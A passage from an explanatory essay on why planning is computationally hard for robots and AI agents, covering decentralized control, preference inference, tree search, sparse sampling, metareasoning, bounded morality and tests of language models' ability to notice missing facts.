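The fixed depth limits accuracy. A robot that models the porter at level 1 may mispredict him if he reasons at level 2. Adding levels never removes this risk entirely, because a perfect modeller would have to model other agents' models of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such a modeller to the halting problem.

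### Two robots with one goal

Other agents are hard to plan for even when their interests don't conflict. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) considers a team whose members share a single score, where each must act only on its own observations. It shows that deciding whether two such agents can achieve a given expected score is NEXP-complete, even when the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states.

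The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Given some types of square tile, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a grid size, the solver must decide whether tiles can fill the grid without breaking a rule. Bernstein and his co-authors turn this into a game for two robots. Each robot learns the position of one randomly chosen cell and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's cell. They lose a point if the cells are the same and the tiles differ, if the cells are neighbours and the tiles break a rule, or if a robot puts the wrong tile in the top left corner.

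Neither robot knows which cell the other has, so each needs a tile ready for every cell. They can be certain of never losing a point only if the whole grid has a valid tiling. On a 1,024-by-1,024 grid, the robots learn their positions in 40 steps, but a complete plan covers 1,048,576 cells.

The robots have the same goal and no reason to deceive each other. If they could compare positions before answering, the game would be easy, because they would only need to find two tiles that fit those two cells.

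Two robots can't plan by working back from the last step, as a single robot can, because the right action for one depends on how the other will respond to observations the first never sees. If each robot has ten actions and two possible observations at each step, a five-step task has 10⁶² pairs of plans, and no comparable shortcut works in every case.

No polynomial-time method exists for this problem. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, so the announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis do not affect it. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ), but this is unproven.

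The difficulty depends on what the agents can see and share, as Garrido-Merchán's survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains.

| What the robots see and share | Finding the best joint plan over a finite horizon |
|---|---|
| Every robot sees the full state | Polynomial in the number of states and joint actions |
| Each robot fully sees its own surroundings, which the others cannot affect, and only the score links them | NP-complete |
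| The state is hidden, but the robots share every observation freely | PSPACE-complete |
| Each robot has only its own observations | NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states |

Two robots that deliver to separate floors and earn a point only if both deliveries arrive on time could fall into the NP-complete case. Even the polynomial case is manageable only for small teams. Garrido-Merchán notes that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

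Free communication helps because it gives every robot the same information, so one planner can treat the team as a single agent. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. The two results are compatible if sending messages carries a penalty. When the penalty exceeds anything a message could gain, the robots do better to stay silent, and they face the original problem again.

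These theorems are about a designer who writes every agent's plan in advance, as a hospital might for a fleet of robots. They don't describe a robot working around a nurse, because no designer writes the nurse's plan. If the robot takes her habits as given, it faces a single-agent planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete at worst over a suitable finite horizon.

### Inferring what someone wants

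To plan around the nurse, the robot also needs to know her habits or her goals, and it can learn about both by watching her. But goals are hard to infer from actions, because actions also depend on what a person believes and how well she plans.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how many numbers it takes to describe a person's behaviour and how many it takes to describe the preferences and beliefs behind it. If the nurse chooses among ten actions in each of 1,000 states, it takes 9,000 independent numbers to describe her behaviour completely. It takes 10,009,001 to describe her preferences, her beliefs about what each action does and how much she discounts the future. Many different combinations of preferences and beliefs therefore produce exactly the same behaviour.

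In practice, the robot may mistake a person's beliefs or constraints for preferences. A porter who never uses the east lift may dislike it, believe it is broken or lack permission to use it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the inferred preferences can also reflect the person's beliefs and constraints.

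Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

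Suppose a nurse gives a patient the right medicine every day. She may be a good planner who wants him to recover. She may instead want him to stay ill, but be such a bad planner that she always does the opposite of what would keep him ill. Or she may want nothing and act purely out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the explanation with the opposite goal is almost as simple as the true one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the true one. For example, one can say that the nurse's only goal at each moment is to do whatever she does, which avoids describing her real goals and biases.

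More computation cannot remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when the observer can predict the nurse perfectly. Such predictions are enough for a robot that only has to keep out of her way, since a well-meaning nurse and an inept one with the opposite goals do the same things. The ambiguity matters if the robot is supposed to help her get what she wants.

Predictions of an agent's behaviour become less reliable when circumstances change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that makes no planning errors, has a known goal and correctly predicts the effect of each of its actions in the setting where it is observed. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In ordinary patients, A works 40% of the time and B 60%. An observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients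 taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, treatment A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. Under the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system uses, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues give an exact test for when past behaviour rules out at least one choice. Past behaviour is more likely to pass if the new circumstances were common in the observations. By the same reasoning, watching a nurse on ordinary days may reveal little about what she would do in a fire.

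Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that it cannot learn from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. A designer could build one in, such as that staff usually want their patients to recover. The robot could then rule out the malicious nurse with almost no computation, but it would misjudge a nurse who really was malicious.

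The common assumption that people choose well except for random slips is riskier, because real mistakes follow patterns. If a tired nurse repeatedly forgets to scan wristbands, a robot that makes this assumption will infer that she prefers not to scan them.

### How deeply people reason

The infinite regress may matter little in practice if people stop after a few levels. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) summarises psychological studies in which most adults handled beliefs nested two or three deep but did much worse at four. These results may overstate how deeply people reason about nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) cites a study in which people could answer some deeply nested questions by a shortcut, and did much worse once the experimenters blocked it.

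Stopping at depth 2 instead of 3 cuts the robot's 8,000 planning problems to about 400, and stopping at depth 1 cuts them to about 20. But according to the experiments on strategic games that *EnactToM* (2026) reviews, the right depth varies from person to person, so the robot may need to estimate it.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do so in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*. Level-0 people follow a simple rule or act at random, and people at each higher level respond to those below. The robot starts with an estimate of the average level and revises it after each encounter. If the estimate starts at 1.5 and counts as much as two encounters, it falls to about 0.83 after the robot sees the porter act at levels 0, 1, 1 and 0.

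If each level responds only to the level directly below, the number of planning problems grows linearly with the depth, not exponentially, and each problem is an MDP, solvable in time polynomial in the number of states. If people respond to a mixture of levels, finding the exact best response requires solving a POMDP again. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by scoring each action as though the robot knew the porter's level, then averaging the scores over the levels. The scores therefore omit the value of anything an action would reveal, such as whether the porter slows down when the robot edges forward. They left experiments to later work, so the method's accuracy is less clear than its reduction in computation.

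*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gets a polynomial-time method by assuming that the other person plans as if everyone could see the full state. Its performance guarantee weakens as its predictions of that person's intentions get worse. Zhu and his co-authors also let everyone's actions depend directly on the true state. Both methods save computation partly by leaving out false beliefs, which can make people hard to predict. They are therefore poorly suited to predicting a nurse who fetches a second dose because she hasn't seen the first.

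### Norms, roles and questions

Hospital staff also follow rules. If beds always go first through doorways, the robot can predict what the porter will do without modelling what he thinks. In an interactive POMDP, such a rule is a simple model, with no beliefs or planning. If one known rule is enough to predict the nurse and another is enough to predict the porter, the robot solves one planning problem instead of 8,000.

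If the robot knows a rule that people follow, it may not need to model their beliefs. Suppose nurses fetch a dose whenever the record shows that none has arrived. The robot can then predict the second dose from the record alone, and prevent it by updating the record.

Norms also settle questions that reasoning leaves open. Game theorists often look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The doorway has two equilibria, since either the robot or the porter can go first while the other waits. Both avoid a collision, and the definition doesn't favour either one, but the rule about beds determines who goes first. With the rule, the robot also doesn't have to compute an equilibrium, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm that works for every two-player game.

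Rules fail when people break them, when two rules conflict, or when an event such as a fire suspends them. A robot that always relies on a rule is also easy to exploit. For example, if it always gives way to hospital beds, anyone can get past it by pushing an empty one.

The robot can sometimes ask people questions instead of inferring what they will do. If it has ten equally likely models of the porter, four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one, provided he answers truthfully and one of the ten is correct. At the doorway, the robot may need to ask only "Are you going first?" When robots and staff tell one another what they have seen, they also move closer to the case in which everyone shares the same observations.

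But asking a question can take more effort than the answer is worth, and a nurse may not know what she will do in an emergency she has never faced. Asking also doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because an answer is more behaviour for the robot to interpret. To interpret it, the robot must also assume that people usually mean what they say, and that assumption would fail with the dishonest operator who tricked Briggs's robot.

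## Methods that avoid exhaustive search

Norms and questions reduce the number of possibilities a robot must consider. Chess and Go programs reduce the number they consider much further. Both games are tightly bounded but still far too large to search exhaustively.

### Tree search in chess and Go

A game that offers about b legal moves in each position and lasts about d moves has roughly bᵈ possible move sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at 35 and d at 80 for chess, and b at 250 and d at 150 for Go. That makes more than 10¹²³ sequences for chess and more than 10³⁵⁹ for Go.

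A program can reduce the depth of its search by looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning, or reduce the breadth by considering only the more promising moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, estimated who was winning with a formula that people had written. Many researchers thought Go was too complex for this approach. For their program AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues trained neural networks to reduce both the depth and the breadth.

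The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move. It learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts, and could then predict the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network improved further by playing against earlier versions of itself. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game played by the improved copy.

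*Monte Carlo tree search* combines the two networks. AlphaGo builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score at each position in the tree.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, use the policy network to give each legal move a starting probability.
3. Estimate the value of the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game played from there to the end.
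4. Include that estimate in the average result of every move along the path.

AlphaGo scores a move by adding its average result so far to a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and nine tries, while move B has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and one try. If the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N), A scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the search tries B. If that try leaves B's average unchanged, B's score falls to 0.55 and the search returns to A. The search therefore tries promising moves most often but still occasionally tries the others. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

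AlphaGo did much of its computation during training. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, using five seconds of computation per move, and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In the match against Fan, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Without any search, its improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

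Methods that avoid exhaustive search do not guarantee finding the best action in limited time. Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but in five seconds it may barely examine a winning move to which the policy network assigns a low probability.

AlphaGo also depends on several features of Go. The rules determine exactly what each move does, so the program can simulate a game without error. They define every legal move, so the policy network has a complete list to choose from. Every game ends with a clear winner, so the value network can learn to predict who will win. Losing a practice game harms no one, so AlphaGo can play millions of them.

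A hospital robot has none of these advantages of Go unless somebody builds a simulator of the ward, and the simulator will include only what its designer thought of. Engineers have used Monte Carlo tree search outside board games, including for scheduling and for planning with hidden states, so a task doesn't need all the features of Go. But the search still needs a way to generate possible futures and score them.

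### Shortening the horizon

A game of Go ends, but the effects of a robot's actions continue, so its designer has to decide how far ahead it should look. Discounting provides one answer, as it did for planning without a deadline. Suppose each step is worth at most R points and counts γ times as much as the step before, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. All the steps after step H can then change the total by at most

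γᴴ × R / (1 − γ)

The robot can ignore those steps once this amount is smaller than the error it can tolerate, ε. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give the horizon at which this happens:

H = log(ε(1 − γ)/R) / log γ

If rewards are at most 1 and the tolerable error is 0.01, the robot needs to look 66 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, and 917 steps ahead with a factor of 0.99. The horizon grows slowly as the stakes rise. If the worst outcome is a million times worse, the horizon for a factor of 0.9 rises from 66 steps to 197.

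With ten actions, though, there are still 10⁶⁶ sequences of 66 steps.

Discounting also involves a moral judgement about time. With a factor of 0.9 and one-second steps, the robot would give an injury 66 seconds from now less than a thousandth of the weight of the same injury now. A factor of 0.9 makes sense if there is a 10% chance at each step that the task will end and nothing after that will matter. That may be true of points in a game, but an injury to a patient still matters after the delivery is over. A designer who wants later harm to count fully must use a factor close to 1 and accept a much longer horizon.

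### Sampling what might happen

A single action can have a huge number of possible results. When a robot moves through a crowded corridor, for example, the people nearby could end up in any of a billion arrangements one step later. Kearns and colleagues proved that the robot doesn't have to consider them all if it has a simulator.

Sparse sampling runs the simulator C times for each of the k available actions, then repeats this from each resulting state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works back from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the C states it led to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of possible states, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. The samples can miss many possible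 outcomes and still give a good enough estimate of the average to choose an action.

With k actions, C samples of each and a horizon of H steps, the tree has about (k × C)ᴴ branches, so it still grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten actions and five samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 312 million simulations, or five minutes at a million a second. Looking ten steps ahead would take about 3,000 years. Guaranteeing a total score within 0.1 of the best possible takes far more samples. For ten actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem's formula requires about nine trillion samples of each action at every state in the tree, and a depth of 101 steps.

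Kearns and colleagues also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner whose only information comes from a simulator. For example, a building's corridors might divide in two 20 times in a row, with a prize at one of the 1,048,576 dead ends. The planner cannot tell a good turn from a bad one until it simulates a route to the prize, so it may have to try every route. The proof does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

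A planner can do better if it has more information or the world has more structure. Kearns and his co-authors suggest taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors less important. One version reduces the running time to its square root, so the planner can look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time. They also suggest merging branches that reach the same state, and replacing the zeros at the ends of the tree with estimates of the value of what comes next. AlphaGo's value network provides such estimates.

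In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) show that a planner can avoid exponential growth by reusing samples. Instead of drawing separate future states for every action, their planner draws one shared set for each time step, and gives a state more weight when the action being evaluated is more likely to lead to it. With 100 shared states per step and ten actions, weighting every next state for each action from each current state takes 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 calculations per step, or two million over 20 steps. They prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy can grow polynomially with the horizon if different actions lead to overlapping sets of states, similar actions have similar values, and the sampled actions include one close to the best.

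These conditions probably hold for steering a robot, because turning the wheels slightly more or less leads to nearly the same place. They don't hold in the building with the hidden prize, where every turn leads somewhere different.

All these methods rely on the simulator being accurate. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the sampling method of Kearns and colleagues assumes a known model of how actions change the world. If the hospital's simulator leaves out spoilt vials, they will not appear in any sample, however many are drawn.

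### Leaving out plans and details

A planner can also limit its work by fixing in advance how many branches it will examine. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Bowman and Grześ, 2021) applies this idea to a kind of planner that neuroscientists use to model the brain. The standard version stores separate beliefs about the future for every possible plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. The new version uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search to choose a fixed number of branches to expand, so its work grows in proportion to that number. But if a task can be solved only by expanding the whole tree, the work still grows exponentially.

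Champion and his co-authors point out another disadvantage of the new planner: it keeps no record of the paths it never explored. Finding out later what would have happened under a different plan requires working that out from the beginning. This matters for moral judgement because Lindner's do-no-harm check depends on whether skipping part of a plan would have avoided harm.

*Abstraction* reduces the search by leaving out details of the environment rather than plans. If each of a corridor's 20 doors can be open or closed, there are about a million possible states, but a robot whose route uses only three of the doors can plan with eight. This fails if something blocks the route and the only way round is through a door the robot left out. As with Savage's small worlds, an abstraction is safe only if the details it omits would not change the decision.

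### Accepting a good enough plan

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually set a standard and take the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this *satisficing*.

If 1% of plans are good enough, a robot that examines plans at random will need to examine 100 on average to find one, whether there are 100,000 plans or 10¹⁵. A robot can also aim for a high rank without knowing what scores are possible. If it examines 459 random plans and picks the best, it has a 99% chance of choosing one from the top 1%.

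However, satisficing works badly when good plans are rare, because even a plan in the top 1% may be worthless. In the building with the hidden prize, only one route in a million reaches the prize, so almost every route in the top 1% ends in an empty room. Simon suggested that people lower their standards when a search takes too long. A robot could do the same when choosing a route, but not when the standard is that nobody gets hurt, unless doing nothing is always an acceptable last resort.

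Like the rule against causing harm, satisficing reduces the number of plans to evaluate but not the work of evaluating each one.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

Metareasoning is reasoning about how much more reasoning is worth doing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the loss caused by the delay.

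Suppose the robot currently plans to take the lift, but ten more seconds of simulation have a 10% chance of revealing that the corridor is two minutes faster. The expected saving is 0.1 × 120 = 12 seconds, which is more than the simulation takes, so the robot should run the simulation. If the chance were 5%, the expected saving would be only six seconds, and the robot should take the lift at once.

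The value of a computation resembles the value of information, except that the robot learns nothing new about the world and only works out the consequences of what it already knows. A logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from such a computation, so the theory applies only to agents with limited time.

But the robot also needs time to estimate the 10%. It could first consider whether that estimate is worth making, but this would take more computation, whose value it would also have to estimate, and so on forever. An agent that tried to make all these decisions optimally would never act.

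Russell and Wefald made the value of a computation much easier to estimate by assuming that the agent would act immediately afterwards. This assumption can undervalue computations that help only in combination, just as a greedy robot assigns no value to either of two weak scanners that are useful only together.

A designer can avoid an endless regress of computing how long to compute by using a stopping rule that takes almost no computation to apply. The simplest is a time limit, such as the five seconds per move in AlphaGo's tournament. A program can also stop when further search cannot change its choice. Suppose it will run 1,000 simulations and play the move it has tried most often. If one move has 600 tries after 900 simulations, no other move can catch up, so the program can stop.

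Kearns and colleagues describe a planner that first finds a rough answer with a shallow tree and a few samples, then repeats the search with a deeper tree and more samples until time runs out. It can therefore act at any moment on the best answer so far.

The designer still has to choose the time limit, but can do so once, by testing different limits on many typical decisions. A limit chosen this way may be badly wrong in an unusual situation. Five seconds is reasonable for choosing a corridor but far too long if a bed is rolling towards a patient.

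### Breadth and depth in moral decisions

An agent with limited computing resources must also decide what to think about. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by their breadth, which is how much of the situation the agent represents, and their depth, which is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences.

They represent a situation as a network in which each point is a person or group and each link is a direct influence. Breadth, b, is the number of points plus the number of links. Their main cost model is

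cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where H is the depth, α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of following its consequences. With a fixed budget, an agent that increases breadth must reduce depth.

Breadth can grow faster than the number of people. Three people who all influence one another make three points and three links, so b = 6. Ten such people make ten points and 45 links, so b = 55. If p is 1 and representation takes negligible computation, the robot can follow three people for 55 steps or ten people for six steps with the same amount of computation.

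Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both limits with a model of an online platform that has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that builds up later. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Horizon | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
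|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead mistakenly sanctions the connector. One that looks further ahead but treats the extremists and the connector as a single group makes the same mistake, because it can't sanction one without the other. Kanwal and colleagues call the resulting loss *moral regret*, which is about 0.32 in this case. They define moral progress as a reduction in expected regret without an increase in the budget.

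They also interpret ethical theories as different ways to spend a limited budget.

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Add up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Exclude forbidden plans, then compare the rest |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Judge a plan by how the worst-off person fares |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Act on learned dispositions |
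| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Focus on close relationships |

On this view, two people with the same values may disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further ahead. The table also shows why rules save less computation as a problem grows. Each additional person or step adds constraints to check, and eventually no plan may satisfy them all.

Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and many philosophers would object to them. A Kantian who refuses to lie, for example, is not usually trying to estimate total welfare with limited computation.

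Kanwal and colleagues' model also leaves out the number of plans to compare, which is the main source of exponential growth. It includes only the computation needed to follow one plan's consequences. The general version of the framework has a factor for the number of plans, which can grow exponentially with depth, but they drop it to isolate the trade-off between breadth and depth. The model therefore shows that considering more people leaves less computation for looking ahead, but it greatly understates the computation needed to find the best plan in the worst case.

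The budget also excludes the computation needed to choose the breadth and depth for each situation, which the framework leaves to an "allocation rule". A real agent would have to use computation to make this choice, which brings back the regress that a simple stopping rule ends.

### How language-model agents choose actions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. An agent built on one typically works in a loop. Software gives the model a description of its goal, the tools it can use and what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search query. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit. Shunyu Yao and colleagues described an early version of this loop, called ReAct, in 2022.

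A language-model agent does not search through all its possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token commands, but the model can write one with about 20 passes through the network. Like AlphaGo's policy network, it uses patterns learned in training to propose a few likely actions. It may compare several of them and predict their effects in written reasoning, and developers can limit the length of that reasoning. Some systems also generate several complete answers and pick one by a vote or with a second model.

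A language model partly avoids the problem that defeated R2D1, Dennett's robot that had to deduce each irrelevant fact before ignoring it. The model doesn't have to go through irrelevant facts, because it writes only about what its training makes likely to come up. But its reasoning may leave out an important fact, such as an unusual side effect, and it may never propose a good but unusual action.

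An agent can also plan much less by observing the result of each action before choosing the next. It then has to choose only 20 actions, instead of filling in the million entries of a complete 20-step plan. This works best when mistakes are reversible. An agent can reopen a closed file after reading an error message, but it may not be able to recover a deleted one.

### Whether an agent needs a predictive model

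An agent that can choose good actions directly from learned patterns might not need to predict consequences at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can respond to what it senses without an internal representation of it.

Researchers use the term *world model* for several things, including models of how actions change a state, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They prove that any agent, whatever its design, must have learned such a model if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

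The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent's first action commits it to one of two goals: that the lift will stick at most k times in the next 100 rides, or that it will stick more often. A capable agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. An observer can offer this choice for different values of k and see where the agent switches from one goal to the other. If it switches at about ten, the observer can infer that the lift sticks about 10% of the time.

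If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals in any of the agent's goals, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.1, the error is at most about 4.5 percentage points. Agents that can achieve longer goals must have more accurate models.

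Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the models recovered from them would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For example, if pressing a button is more likely than any other action to open a door, an agent can learn to press it without knowing how often it works.

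Rare events are another exception. If the lift has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the error bound for the agent in the earlier example is about 47 times the true probability. The agent could therefore be highly capable without having learned that the danger exists.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible harm, such as a patient's death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that the result holds for agents capable of fewer goals than the original theorem required, but it still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

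Neither result requires an agent to plan with its model. A trained network may contain the model's information without simulating anything before it acts. Learned behaviour can therefore replace much of the search at the moment of decision, but the agent still has to learn how the world works. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where no such model can be learned in advance, the agent has to learn as it acts, and only as fast as the environment responds.

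### Whether approximation is any easier

Every method so far gives up the certainty of finding the best action, but an approximate answer does not always take less computation than an exact one. For many problems, finding an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the right one is also NP-hard. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij made this point in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), objecting to psychologists who set aside hardness results by saying that the mind only approximates.

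Several of the earlier proofs support this objection. Dagum and Luby showed that it holds for estimating probabilities, and Krause and Guestrin showed that it holds for estimating the value of a set of checks. In the building with the hidden prize, too, a planner needs exponentially many simulations even to come close to the best score.

One reply to worst-case results is that an agent needs to do well only on the cases it meets. AlphaGo is not guaranteed to play almost perfectly in every position, but it wins because its networks evaluate the positions that arise in real games well enough.

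This reply is compatible with the objection if someone can explain why the cases the agent meets are easier. Van Rooij's own proposal, fixed-parameter tractability, is one way to do this. For instance, the robot can calculate probabilities exactly if its network of causes has a low treewidth. Without such an explanation, the only evidence that a method works is that it has worked so far.

Past success is good evidence in a stable setting, but an open environment can produce cases unlike any the agent has met. People may also look for cases the agent handles badly. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, by leading it into positions it misjudged. Their program was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

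## Controlled experiments

Experimenters can construct unfamiliar cases to test how an agent handles them. For example, they can delete one fact from a task or hide the rules of a game, then count how often the agent still succeeds. In a small enough simulation, they can also count every step of the agent's computation.

### Timing three ethical algorithms

Stenseke and Balkenius made such a count for three algorithms that choose actions by their moral consequences. Each simulated environment had ten situations, and each situation offered a set of actions with random values between −40 and +40. The algorithms started without these values and learned each one by performing the action. Each algorithm made 300 decisions in all, so it met the same situations many times.

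*ConsExplore* tries every action in a situation, then compares all the recorded values whenever that situation returns. *ConsExploit* tries actions until one has a positive value, then keeps using it. *ConsExploreDeo*, the rule-storing agent that needed only a twentieth of the computation, explores as fully as ConsExplore. All three levelled off after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit's results were only acceptable, but it was much faster than ConsExplore.

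Exploration also causes harm, which a count of steps does not measure. Suppose a situation offers ten actions and every value from −40 to +40 is equally likely. On average, ConsExploit will perform about one harmful action before it finds an acceptable one worth about 20. The other two algorithms will perform about five harmful actions and find an action worth about 33. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend full exploration only where no action has a devastating result, so a robot should not learn about a patient's medicines this way.

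The experiment measured computation in algorithm steps instead of seconds, so the results don't depend on the computer. For ConsExplore, the number of steps per decision grows in proportion to the number of actions it compares. Following a stored rule takes the same few steps regardless of the number of actions. The rule would become wrong if the consequences changed, but they never did in the simulation. The experiment tracked computation from one decision to the next, but it did not measure how computation grows with the number of situations, because every environment had ten.

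ConsExplore's exhaustive search worked because each decision involved a single action with a fixed value, no later steps and no other people, which kept the number of possibilities manageable. The experiment therefore shows that repeating an exhaustive search is wasteful, but not at what point such a search becomes infeasible.

### Solving a problem and noticing that it is incomplete

Those algorithms had all the information they needed after trying each action. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether language models can identify a fact missing from a problem. In one example, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the model has to say how many are left. It should ask how many she had at the start, not how many she ate, which the problem already states.

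Each problem is missing at most one fact, and the model picks a question from a list. The problems include school mathematics, logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits, and plans for stacking blocks when the position of one block is unknown. In some of the planning problems, the shortest plan is the same wherever that block is, so the right answer is that no question is needed, since a check that cannot change a decision has no value.

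| Method | Mathematics in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Systematic search, 5 steps deep | 100% | 81% | 27% |
| Systematic search, 10 steps deep | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

The systematic search is a simple program that tries every possibility up to a fixed depth. At a depth of ten steps, it easily beat every language model on logic and planning. Exhaustive search suited these problems well because the lists contained only about 40 questions on average, but someone first had to translate each problem into a form that a program could search.

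Li and colleagues also gave the models complete versions of the problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved at least one complete version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but picked the right question for only 27% of the incomplete ones. Lucky guesses probably account for some of its success on the complete versions, since the answers were true or false and one correct answer per problem was enough to count. In planning, Gemini's score rose only from 47% to 54% when the researchers excluded problems it could not solve even when complete. Weak planning therefore explains only a small part of its errors.

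Choosing a question is also easier for the models than detecting that one is needed. In another test, which allowed the answer "not sure", about 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave that answer less than 5% of the time. The ability to detect that something was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to identify what it was (0.09 for logic and 0.11 for planning).

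These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are very good at using facts they are given. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on texts that give familiar words special meanings. When the question stated the new meaning, the model followed it in 99.8% of 1,244 cases. On a different set of questions, which used invented vocabularies without defining them, it was wrong 18.2% of the time. Its error rate was 36.5% for common words with a new meaning, 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning.

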